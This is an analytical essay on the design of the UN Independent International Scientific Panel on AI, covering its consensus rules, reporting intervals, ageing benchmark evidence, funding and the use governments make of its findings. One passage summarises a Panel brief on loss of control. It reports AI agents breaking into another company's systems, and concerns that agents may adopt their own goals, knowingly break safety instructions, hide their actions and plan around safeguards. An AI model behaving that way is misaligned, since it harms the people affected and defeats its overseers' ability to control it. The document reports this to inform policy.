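
Ressa said that forty people who have to agree "build toward the center", and told governments to treat the report as the minimum level of the members' concern. Brysse and colleagues found the same restraint among climate scientists. The report may therefore understate the most serious risks, even though no diplomat edited the text.

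A final decision on the whole report makes it hard to record dissent on a single finding. An economist who rejected one sentence about wages would have to make a formal statement days before publication or let the sentence pass, and most people would let it pass. Members would probably record dissent more often if they could attach a short note to a single finding, and readers would learn more from the notes than from a formal statement on the whole report.

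The size of the majority is also unclear. Bengio spoke of including points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but gave no number. In a group of 40, that could mean 21 people or 35. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish the threshold, along with its method for assessing evidence and handling minority views. The UK had made a similar request when the Assembly appointed the members. The co-chairs have already explained much of the procedure aloud, so writing it down should take very little time.

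Tucker and colleagues also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports. The United Nations states explicitly that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The resolution lets governments question the co-chairs twice a year but contains no provision for them to change the text.

### One sentence about jobs under each design

Suppose the experts drafted this sentence from the evidence on young workers: "AI has contributed to a fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed US occupations (limited evidence, medium agreement)." The sentence is cautious, but governments could still dispute much of it. At the June briefing, Bangladesh asked about job losses in freelancing, garments and outsourced services. South Korea wanted policy to rest on evidence rather than fear, and India asked for equal attention to AI's benefits.

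| Design | Who can change the sentence | Where disagreement appears | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, by consensus, if the chapters support the new wording | Mostly in compromise wording | A longer and vaguer sentence, or none |
| IPBES | The same | The same | The same |
| Oxford proposal | 27 of the 40 states on the council | Footnotes from individual states | The original with footnotes, or a majority's version |
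| The Panel | Its own members | A statement at the end of the report | A sentence that most members accept |

In an IPCC session, the United States might object to being the only country named. Others might ask the authors to mention the Danish results or the new jobs that AI could create. Bangladesh might want its own industries included, but the authors would have to refuse if they had no studies to cite. After some hours, delegates might settle on a sentence such as "Studies in some countries have found lower employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while national studies have not detected an effect on total employment."

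That version is accurate, and the added comparison is useful. But it no longer includes where the jobs disappeared or the claim that AI contributed. If one delegation refused even this, the summary might omit young workers entirely. IPBES would probably produce the same result, because its governments have the same power over each line.

Under the Oxford proposal, a single objecting government could not remove the claim about AI's contribution, but it could add a footnote saying that it considered the cause unproven, which would be a fair point in this case. The greater danger is that a large majority, such as twenty-seven governments worried about unemployment, could change "has contributed to" to "is causing", and the experts could not stop them.

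The Panel could publish its sentence without asking any government to approve it. The members who work for technology companies would have an interest in the wording, since their employers sell AI to businesses that might otherwise hire beginners. Recusal would be less practical here than in a brief about one company, because the same interest would affect everything the Panel wrote about employment. Publishing the members' affiliations beside the chapter would at least let readers take that interest into account.

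Written comments from governments help the IPCC's authors improve their summaries, and similar comments might have improved a sentence the Panel has already published on this evidence. The members wrote that "early evidence on productivity impacts is mixed and institution-dependent", and then cited the fall in young Americans' employment and the Danish figures on hours, wages and hiring. None of these figures measures productivity, and an economist in a labour ministry would probably have noticed this.

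Governments could make such comments without the power to approve the text. The Panel would send them the draft during its outside review, publish their comments with the authors' replies, and leave the final wording to its members. A government that still objected could say so in the annex.

This would not commit governments to the findings as approving a text does, but the resolution offers another way to get some of that commitment. The co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Governments could endorse particular findings there, including one about young workers, and argue at length over how to describe them. The Panel's sentence would already be published, so anyone could compare it with the governments' wording.

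## How often to report

The Panel can publish every year because governments do not approve its text. Neither the IPCC nor IPBES attempts this with its main assessments. A yearly report may still be too infrequent for test results on AI models, which go out of date within months, and too frequent for evidence about schools and wages, which takes years to collect. Many small governments also lack the staff to read what the UN already sends them.

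### Intervals in use

The IPCC completed its main assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gaps grew from five years to more than eight, so the usual description of a five-to-seven-year cycle no longer quite fits. If the next Synthesis Report comes out in late 2029 as planned, the gap will shrink to about six and a half years.

IPBES takes about three years to produce an assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but it usually changes the subject each time. It published its first global assessment of biodiversity in 2019 and plans the second for 2028, leaving nine years between updates on the overall picture. The Panel's thematic briefs could have the same drawback, because its members are not required to return to a subject.

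The expert panels that advise governments on the Montreal Protocol offer a more useful model. The treaty calls for assessments at least every four years. Separate panels cover the science of ozone, the effects of its loss on people and nature, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals that deplete it. Between full assessments, the technology panel reports on progress every year and the panel on effects publishes shorter updates, so readers can learn what has changed since the last full assessment.

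The International AI Safety Report follows a faster version of this pattern. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Two Key Updates came out between them, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards, because the field was moving too fast for one publication a year.

| Body | Full assessments | Gap | Published in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014, 2023 | 5 to just over 8 years | Special Reports on single subjects |
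| IPBES | Global assessment in 2019, next planned for 2028 | 9 years | Assessments of other subjects, about 3 years' work each |
| Ozone panels | Every four years | 4 years | Progress reports and updates, mostly annual |
| International AI Safety Report | January 2025, February 2026 | About 1 year | Key Updates in October and November 2025 |
| The Panel | Preliminary report in July 2026, comprehensive report due for May 2027 | About 10 months | Briefs in September and November 2026 |

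The Panel's interval will vary too, because the Global Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside other UN meetings. If governments continue the Dialogue and return to Geneva in July 2028, the second interval will be about 14 months.

### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

Governments have failed at six in-person meetings in a row to agree when the IPCC's next three working group reports should come out. The latest meeting was in Addis Ababa in October. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting, some governments want all three reports published before the end of the "global stocktake", the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that concludes at a summit in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in wanting the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions published afterwards.

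The main argument for waiting is that developing countries need more time to review and approve the reports (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). The figures partly support this. Delegates were still considering four timetables, all of which put the report on physical science in April or May 2028 (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The IPCC selected that report's authors in August 2025, so they would have at most 33 months, compared with about 42 in the previous cycle.

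The four options differ mainly in when the other two reports would appear. The impacts report could appear between July 2028 and April 2029, and the report on cutting emissions between September 2028 and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even the fastest option would get only the physical science report to the experts in time, though ministers would have all three at the summit.

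The countries with the fewest reviewers mostly want reports sooner. Groups representing small islands and the least developed countries favour 2028, while Saudi Arabia, China and India support 2029, according to EconoTimes' *EU Presses for IPCC Reports Before 2028 Global Stocktake*. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the continued delay was a "travesty". The small islands and least developed countries would presumably rather have little time to check a report than have it miss the five-yearly stocktake.

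Carbon Brief reported that governments agreed a budget for 2027 at an online session that ended on 4 December, but postponed a decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If Skea was right, the governments that favoured a slower timetable have got much of what they wanted by not agreeing. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading", because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

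The General Assembly wrote the interval between the Panel's reports into its resolution. This gives the Panel some protection, because a government that dislikes its findings can't postpone the next report by disputing the date.

### How governments settled on one report a year

The proposal for annual assessments is older than the Panel. Pouget and colleagues noted in August 2024 that drafts of the Global Digital Compact included it. In its elements paper of February 2025, the United Nations proposed that the Panel produce assessments "at least once per year" and specialised briefs whenever it thought them necessary. The zero draft in March, which Morse and colleagues quote, provided for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report".

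In its final resolution, the UN General Assembly replaced the minimum with a fixed number. The Panel is to produce one annual summary report, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The members therefore have no clear authority to publish two full reports in a year, but they can write as many briefs as they like. Read strictly, "including" could mean that the briefs belong inside the annual report, but the members publish them separately, which is more useful.

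Negotiators also dropped two provisions of the elements paper, which called for the report to come out before the Global Dialogue and for all the Panel's publications to be available in the six official UN languages. The resolution requires only that the Panel present its report at the Dialogue. The Panel could comply by publishing it in one language that morning, but few delegates would then have read it before discussing it.

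### The age of the evidence in use

A report's evidence starts to age before publication. Suppose reports come out every T months and authors stop admitting new research L months before each one. The newest evidence is then L months old on publication day and L + T months old when the next report appears. If readers consult the report evenly over that period, the newest evidence is on average L + T/2 months old when they read it.

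An annual report with a three-month lag therefore has an average evidence age of 9 months and a maximum of 15. For a report every six years with a six-month lag, the figures are 42 and 78 months. Much of the evidence in either report would be older, because the calculation starts from the newest study the authors could include. People probably read a report most in its first weeks, which lowers the average. But an official may copy a figure into a national strategy and leave it there for years.

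Cutting a month from the lag, L, lowers the average age by a month, while cutting a month from the interval, T, lowers it by only two weeks. Switching from annual to half-yearly reports would therefore lower the average age by three months. The Panel could achieve the same reduction with an annual report by publishing three months sooner after the evidence cut-off, but it could hardly do so without giving up the outside review or the translations.

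### What nine months means for AI capabilities

According to the United Nations preliminary report, the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, task length grows by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.8 by the time evidence is nine months old, and by a factor of 64 to 1,448 by the time it is 42 months old. Just before the next annual report, when the previous report's evidence is 15 months old, the factor is between 4 and 13.

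The lower figure for 42 months is much better supported than the higher one. METR (2026), which developed the measure, found that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which amounts to roughly 64-fold growth every 42 months. The figure of 1,448 assumes that the recent four-month doubling time will continue for three and a half years, and nobody can know whether it will.

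METR published new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues judge that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but METR's own figure was seven months.

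Task lengths may now be doubling in less than four months. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from earlier in November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If task lengths across the field also began to grow twice as fast, they would double every two to three and a half months. A figure nine months old would then be too low by a factor of 6 to 23. Extrapolating from one company's internal data to the whole field is a large step, but the Panel should still recalculate the doubling time for each report.

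The trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of the task length a given model can handle were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

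A 10% error in the doubling time matters little for an annual report, since it widens the nine-month range only to about 2.2 to 5.7 times. Over 42 months, the same error widens the range to roughly 44 to 3,250 times. The calculation for a six-year cycle therefore shows that the evidence on capabilities would be far out of date, but not by how much.

### Why task length is only a proxy

Tenfold increases in task length can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

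METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam was testing other people's projections rather than METR's own measurements. Still, a government that used the chart to judge what AI can do in an office would probably overestimate AI's abilities.

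AI also improves faster at some kinds of task than others. Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America describes a new METR task in which models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A statement about AI's coding ability may therefore need correcting within months, while one about its judgement in choosing research questions could last longer.

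Findings about how AI affects people usually change more slowly than findings about the technology. The United Nations report describes a sequence that begins with technology and moves through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. A new model can be available worldwide the day it is released, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to pay for it, train staff, prepare its data and change its routines. Managers may also be unsure whether it will be worth the money. A finding about hospital costs could therefore remain accurate through several generations of models.

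A finding can also go out of date while capabilities stay the same, for example when a company removes a safeguard, a parliament passes a law, or a better study contradicts an earlier one. In 2027, the Panel could count how many of its July 2026 findings it had to change in each domain. That count would be a better guide to how often each domain needs a new assessment than a capability curve.

### How quickly the July benchmark figures age

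The United Nations report has a chart of results on three benchmarks up to April or May 2026 (the chart's title and caption give different months). The results were about two months old when the report was published, but will be about a year old by the Dialogue in May 2027.

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen by 37 percentage points in 16 months, or a little over two points a month. At that rate, the Panel's figure of 45% would be about 16 points too low after seven months, so a minister who quoted it in December as the state of the art would probably be giving a badly outdated figure.

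Later scores may also be hard to compare with the Panel's 45%, because the report does not state whether the models could use tools. A model that can search the web or run code may answer more questions than the same model without those tools.

Scores on the other two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, were already so high in July that they cannot rise much further and will be of little use for measuring later progress. The FrontierMath score also covers only the first three tiers of the test, which the Panel mentions in the chart's legend but not in the text, where most readers will find the number.

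The Panel could move such figures to an online table and update it every three months. Each entry would give the date, the model, the test version and whether the model had tools. The annual report could then explain what the changes mean, which takes more time and review than copying a score.

### The case for slower reports

Slower reports allow more scrutiny. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls the IPCC and IPBES cycles "infamously long" but says their drafts are thoroughly reviewed. It also notes that the Panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

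More time also lets more governments take part. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to take several years over its report partly because they valued the process of reaching consensus as well as the resulting text. The officials involved also meet in other negotiations and make policy at home. An annual cycle gives them little time to work through the evidence with the report's authors.

For many social questions, an annual report would have little new to assess. The United Nations report states that about a third of teachers used AI as of 2024, and that around 40% had received training in it. These figures were already about two years old in July 2026. Without a new survey, the 2027 report will have to repeat them or leave them out. Repeating them under a new date could make old data look current, and pressure to report something new might lead to one small study being given too much weight.

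Short documents on predictable dates would ease the burden on small states more than long gaps between reports would. The Panel published a report and two briefs in less than five months, and its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly twice a year. That is a lot for a ministry with one AI adviser, especially when fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy to guide what the adviser reads. But the same adviser would find it even harder to get through a report like the IPCC's 2,392 pages on physical science, even if such reports were rare.

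### Four timetables compared

The table applies the evidence-age formula to four options, with an assumed lag of three months for annual and half-yearly reports and six months for a full report every four years.

| Timetable | Average age of newest evidence | Greatest age | Regular documents a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 9 months | 15 months | 1 | Little time for review or for slow subjects |
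| Full report every four years, with annual updates | 30 months for the full report, 9 for updates | 54 months for the full report, 15 for updates | 1 | Readers have to combine two documents |
| Half-yearly working group reports, plus an annual report | 6 months for the group reports | 9 months for the group reports | 9 | Needs many more experts |
| Briefs after particular events | Depends on the event | No limit unless the Panel revises the brief | None fixed | Dramatic events crowd out slow changes |

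Morse and colleagues proposed the half-yearly option, in which each of four working groups would publish a report and then an update six months later. A central committee would draft the annual report from the first reports and add material from the updates. A group could release a preliminary draft as soon as its members agreed on it, and would consult the committee before publishing the final version.

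The scheme would need 60 to 80 outside experts, meeting every two weeks, as well as the committee's 15 to 20 members. Morse and colleagues proposed the extra experts because they doubted that committee members could write everything within a year. The Panel's 40 members would face the same problem. The annual report might also be less up to date than the group reports it drew on. If a group's evidence were three months old when its report was published and the committee needed another three months, the evidence in the annual report would be six months old at publication. Over the following year, it would be 12 months old on average, instead of 9.

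Full reports with annual updates best suit the AI topics that change more slowly. A three-year cycle would fit the Panel better than a four-year one, because its members serve for three years. The resolution still requires a summary report every year, so each update would have to be complete enough on its own to count as one.

### What a brief can do in three months

The Panel's September brief shows how quickly its members can respond to an event. In July 2026, AI agents that one company was testing broke into another company's systems. The brief came out on 21 September, less than 12 weeks later. If the members had saved their assessment for the next annual report, governments would not have received it until May 2027, more than seven months after the brief.

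*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The panel's members concluded that stopping the incident it discusses gives no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. Their most serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Safeguards that work now might fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them.

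The brief also covers practices that other high-risk industries use, such as incident reporting in aviation and independent scrutiny in medicine. A government could start adapting these without waiting for the comprehensive report. The members also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

The speed reduced the quality of the Panel's press release. Most of a sentence appears twice in a quotation from one member, which is harmless. But the release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping conclusion to base on one incident, even alongside wider research. A reviewer with a few more weeks might have asked for more cautious wording.

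Event-driven briefs also favour sudden harms such as break-ins, which have a date and make headlines, over gradual ones such as a fall in hiring or a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. No event prompted the November brief on capacity-building, so the members evidently do not rely on events alone. They could still set a rule for event-driven briefs, such as writing one only when new evidence would change a published finding or reveal a serious risk that the last report missed.

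Each brief should also state a date by which the members will confirm, revise or withdraw it, such as the date of the next annual report. Otherwise an official might still be using the September brief in 2029, when today's AI agents will probably be obsolete.

### Matching the interval to the subject

The Panel does not have to cover every subject in equal depth each year. The intervals suggested below are based on how quickly the evidence changes and how much harm an outdated finding could do.

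| Subject | Suggested interval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores and task lengths | Online table every three months | Scores change with each new model, and a table needs little review |
| Cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control | Every annual report, with briefs when the evidence changes | Capabilities change within months, and an outdated finding could be dangerous |
| Deepfakes, persuasion and elections | Every annual report | The tools improve quickly, and some countries vote every year |
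| Energy and water use | Every annual report, once companies use standard measures | Use may grow quickly, but current figures are hard to compare |
| Laws and other governance instruments | Every two years | A new rule needs time to take effect before anyone can evaluate it |
| Jobs, wages and productivity | Full review every three years, with a short annual note on major studies | Economic effects follow adoption, and official statistics take time |
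| Health, education and agriculture | Full review every three years | Good trials and surveys often take years |
| Child development and reliance on chatbots | Full review every three years, with a brief if acute harm appears | Long-term effects require studies that follow the same children |

The members could review the three slowest-moving subjects in turn, so that each annual report contained one full review along with the faster-moving security findings. They would first need a baseline for every subject, which the comprehensive report in 2027 could provide. The rotation could then begin in 2028 with employment, where studies already conflict and governments are making decisions about training.

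The drawback of a rotation is that a government may need advice on children in a year devoted to jobs. The members could review a subject earlier than scheduled if a major study appeared, or publish a brief. They would also have to plan for February 2029, when all their terms end and the remaining reviews may pass to people who did not work on the baseline.

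## Funding, staff and use of the findings by governments

The General Assembly has not guaranteed the Panel the staff or money to sustain a rotation of reviews that runs to 2029. The IPCC, which also depends on voluntary contributions, has operated since 1988, but in December 2026 it came within weeks of having to suspend much of its work.

### How the IPCC pays for its work

Governments and a few organisations pay into the IPCC's trust fund, and most of the money helps people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings. According to IPCC (2026), the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent 6.9 million. It began 2026 with 14.7 million in cash, about two years' spending at the 2025 rate.

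The reports due in 2028 and 2029 will make the next few years more expensive. The table shows what would happen if the IPCC carried out its plans and contributions stayed at their 2025 level.

| Year | Planned spending (CHF million) | Contributions (CHF million) | Cash at end of year (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 7.6 | 3.8 | –0.1 |
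| 2029 | 6.7 | 3.8 | –3.0 |

The IPCC's money would run out just as its main reports were due. To finish them and keep 5 million francs for an orderly closure, it would need 5.8 million francs a year, 52% more than it received in 2025. But Inside Climate News reported in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the fund had shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying. By mid-2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of that year's approved budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

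The IPCC found only one set of cuts that would keep it solvent beyond 2029 on its 2025 income. Under those cuts, it would hold every meeting online and would not edit, translate or print any of its new reports. Before the online session in December, more than 30 African countries warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than 10 managed to. Online meetings would therefore exclude many of the people whose travel the fund mainly exists to pay for.

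The IPCC was nearly unable to spend even the money it already had, because its secretariat needs a budget agreed by governments, and some governments opposed proposals that seemed to favour one timetable for the reports. In the spring, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Inside Climate News that the finances caused no "existential angst". By December, he called the situation "existential" and the partial budget for 2027 a "severe compromise".

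The trust fund also covers only part of the cost of an assessment. The authors are volunteers, and each working group has a technical support unit, a small office that organises meetings, compiles drafts and tracks review comments. A developed country that supplies one of the group's co-chairs usually pays for the unit. This gives the authors dedicated staff, but a single government can withdraw them. In February 2025 NASA ended the contract for Working Group III's unit.

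### Who pays for the Panel

In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources and mandates", meaning with staff and money the UN already has. It also encouraged governments, companies, foundations and others to make voluntary contributions, and said these should be public.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names four donors in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation set up by the founder of eBay. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not state how much each gave, or which contributions were money and which were in kind, so readers cannot tell whether one donor paid for nearly everything.

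The IPCC is much more open about its donors. Its budget document, IPCC (2025), lists each member country's yearly cash contributions since the fund began. The Panel could quickly publish a similar list, with an estimated value for in-kind help. This would also make it easier to judge Ahmed's allegation about donors' ties to AI companies.

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) points out that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many international bodies meant to serve the global South. It argues that such support should bring shared ownership as well as the donors' agendas. A donor can influence the Panel without touching the text by offering to fund a brief on one subject and not another. Contributions that the members can spend on any part of their work would reduce that risk.

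The resolution would allow AI companies to contribute. None of the four donors is an AI company, and the Panel should announce that it will not accept money from them. It already has to manage potential conflicts of interest among members who work for technology companies, and a donation from one of their employers would make its independence much harder to defend.

The Panel is safer than the IPCC in one respect, because no assembly of governments has to agree its budget by consensus. A single country therefore cannot freeze its spending to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. But the Panel has only four named donors, so losing one could be serious, and it has not published any figure for its reserves.

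### The secretariat and rivalry between UN agencies

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the Panel's secretariat under Amandeep Singh Gill. The preliminary report lists eight other ODET staff: three for coordination, two for fundraising and logistics, and three for communications. They worked alongside the three drafters from UN University and the nine rapporteurs, who came from five other parts of the UN. The list does not show how many of these people worked on the Panel full-time.

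The Panel had as many people for communications as for drafting. The slips in the preliminary report's references and figures suggest that the Panel should next recruit people to check sources and handle review comments, as the IPCC's technical support units do.

Governments had not wanted ODET to run the secretariat alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke explains that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor funding. They fight over responsibilities, lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including a working group of the agencies with an interest in AI.

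As a compromise, ODET coordinates the work, raises money and runs communications, while other agencies supply the rapporteurs. This spreads influence among the agencies but may also bring their rivalry into the secretariat. Three of the nine rapporteurs came from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), both of which have their own AI programmes. Tanner and colleagues report that on 2 July, the day after the Panel published its report, the ITU's head helped launch a commission on AI made up of heads of state, company executives and UN officials. The commission does not assess science, but it will probably seek the attention of the same ministers as the Panel.

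Several rules protect the content from this rivalry. The drafters report to UN University only on administrative matters, although they have to share their work with the rest of the secretariat. The members are legally UN "experts on mission", which makes them subject to rules on conduct and accountability. Under the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, that status also protects them from legal action over what they write for the UN, which could matter if they assess a wealthy company's failures.

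These rules do not guarantee the Panel staff or money. Even if ODET cannot change the report's wording, it can still influence the report by deciding whether there is enough money for another meeting or an outside fact-checker. The Panel would be more independent if its co-chairs agreed an annual budget with ODET in advance and published it.

### What governments did with the first report

The Panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July, the first day of the Global Dialogue. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page allotted one hour to the presentation. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service,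 gives a higher figure of more than 170 countries, still short of the UN's 193 members.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and urged that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel's co-chairs had deliberately made no recommendations, so the roles were roughly as the General Assembly intended, with scientists describing the problem and politicians proposing what to do.

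Officials did not always convey the Panel's caution. The Panel had just listed seven areas in which it could not draw confident conclusions, but Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue, told reporters, "We already have the scientific evidence" (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, automatic transcript).

Governments did not vote on the findings or adopt a joint declaration in Geneva. The formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs, published by September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

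- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

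This evidence suggests that governments most readily took up what they already believed. The co-chairs' first point is almost the same as the Panel's conclusion that access to AI tools does not by itself bring equal benefits. But governments had already ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Dialogue, so the Panel may have had little influence on that point. The Panel's central warning, that safeguards are falling behind AI's capabilities, does not appear in any of the four areas.

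Some participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were more positive, and thought the report had widened the UN's debate beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract and were unsure what would follow, partly because of changes in the UN's leadership. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the Panel will present its first comprehensive report under a new Secretary-General.

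Most formal steps since July have concerned the next meeting. On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair the 2027 Dialogue.

### How a finding could reach a decision

When the Panel's co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, governments did not yet have the report, so they could ask about the Panel's methods and plans but not its conclusions. A second exchange is allowed each year, and holding it in the autumn would give officials time to read the report and discuss it at home. The co-chairs could then ask governments which findings they had used and which were too vague to use.

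The next formal opportunity to raise the Panel's findings is the consultations on AI governance priorities that the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must hold. The UN General Assembly told them to take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from "other stakeholders", but did not mention the Panel's reports. A finding such as the warning about safeguards could therefore disappear from the process if a Dialogue's co-chairs omit it from their summary and no government raises it again.

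The 2027 co-chairs could prevent this by attaching a list of the Panel's main findings to the consultation documents. Governments could still reject any finding as a priority, but they would have to do so knowing what the Panel had found.

### Research on whether assessments change policy

Researchers have used several methods to study how climate science influences policy, but none can reliably show what governments would have done without the IPCC.

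One way to measure governments' use of findings is to count citations in policy documents. In 2016 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues searched such documents for references to about 191,000 research papers on climate change, and found that only 1.2% of the papers had been mentioned at least once. The share may be low partly because they could search only a limited set of documents. Officials may also cite an assessment instead of the studies behind it, in which case a low count for papers would suggest that assessments are useful. Citations also don't show whether a source changed anyone's mind.

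Interviews can show more about why people use or ignore a report. In a 2001 study, Frank Biermann found that global environmental assessments had limited influence on experts in India, which he linked partly to the low participation of scientists from developing countries. That supports the case for a Panel with members from 37 countries. But interviewees may not remember what persuaded them, and one country's experience two decades ago may not apply elsewhere.

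A third approach is to trace one decision step by step. On 8 October 2018 the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming. A week later, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether to tighten the country's target for 2050. They recommended net-zero emissions in May 2019, and Parliament put the target into law in June. The report probably affected the timing and content of the advice, but it is hard to know whether Britain would have adopted the target anyway. Ministers had announced in April 2018 that they would seek the advice once the IPCC had reported, and the Paris Agreement and large street protests had also increased the pressure.

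All governments receive an IPCC report at the same time, so researchers have no comparison group for measuring its effect on policy. Jonas Hjort and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment with another kind of research. They offered some Brazilian mayors, chosen at random, a session on studies showing that reminder letters encourage people to pay their taxes. Attending made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This is good evidence that research can change policy, but the letters were a cheap, simple and already tested policy, and few findings about AI lead so directly to a remedy.

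Governments failed at six meetings to agree on the IPCC's next timetable, which is indirect evidence of the IPCC's influence. They would be unlikely to argue for so long about whether reports should appear before the 2028 global stocktake if they thought the reports had no effect. This shows that they expect the IPCC to influence negotiations, but not that it changes their domestic policies.

### Signs of use that the Panel could measure

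The Panel could start measuring its own influence with the 2027 report. Each possible sign leaves something out:

| Sign of use | How to measure it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in laws, regulations and national strategies | Search official documents once a year, in as many languages as possible | Officials who use a finding without naming the source, and governments that drop a bad plan because of one |
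| Findings in the Dialogue's summaries | Compare each main finding with the co-chairs' text | Whether governments already agreed, and what they do afterwards |
| New official statistics | Count countries that start to measure AI use or its effects on jobs | Countries that cannot afford new surveys |
| UN projects based on a finding | Review agencies' plans for capacity-building | Whether an agency cites the Panel mainly to win funding |
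| Officials' own accounts | Survey the same ministries before a report and a year after it | Confidential decisions, and the difference between real use and polite answers |

Citations in laws are the easiest sign of government use to count, but among the slowest to appear. Britain took eight months to change its climate target, even though it already had a climate law to amend. New statistics may appear sooner, and they matter because the Panel has asked for better national data on wages and jobs. Counting the UN projects that use the Panel's work would also show whether agencies are acting on the resolution, which encourages them to consider that work when they help countries build capacity.

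The survey would be most informative if the Panel chose by lot which ministries to brief first, an idea taken from the Brazilian experiment. Its members cannot brief every interested ministry straight after publication. If 60 ministries asked for a briefing and the members had time for 30 in the first six months, they could draw those 30 at random and brief the others later. Comparing the two groups before the second round of briefings would show whether the first had changed any plans. The groups would be small and officials would talk to one another, so only a large effect would be detectable. Even so, this would be better evidence than a list of favourable quotations.

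An outside university should do the measuring. The Panel and ODET both need good results to raise money, so they should not grade themselves.

### The review that may decide the Panel's future

Governments may decide the future of both the Panel and the Dialogue at the review of the Global Digital Compact, which has no fixed date. Tanner and colleagues place the review in May 2027, but the UN General Assembly assigned it to a session that runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The Dialogue in May is meant to inform the review.

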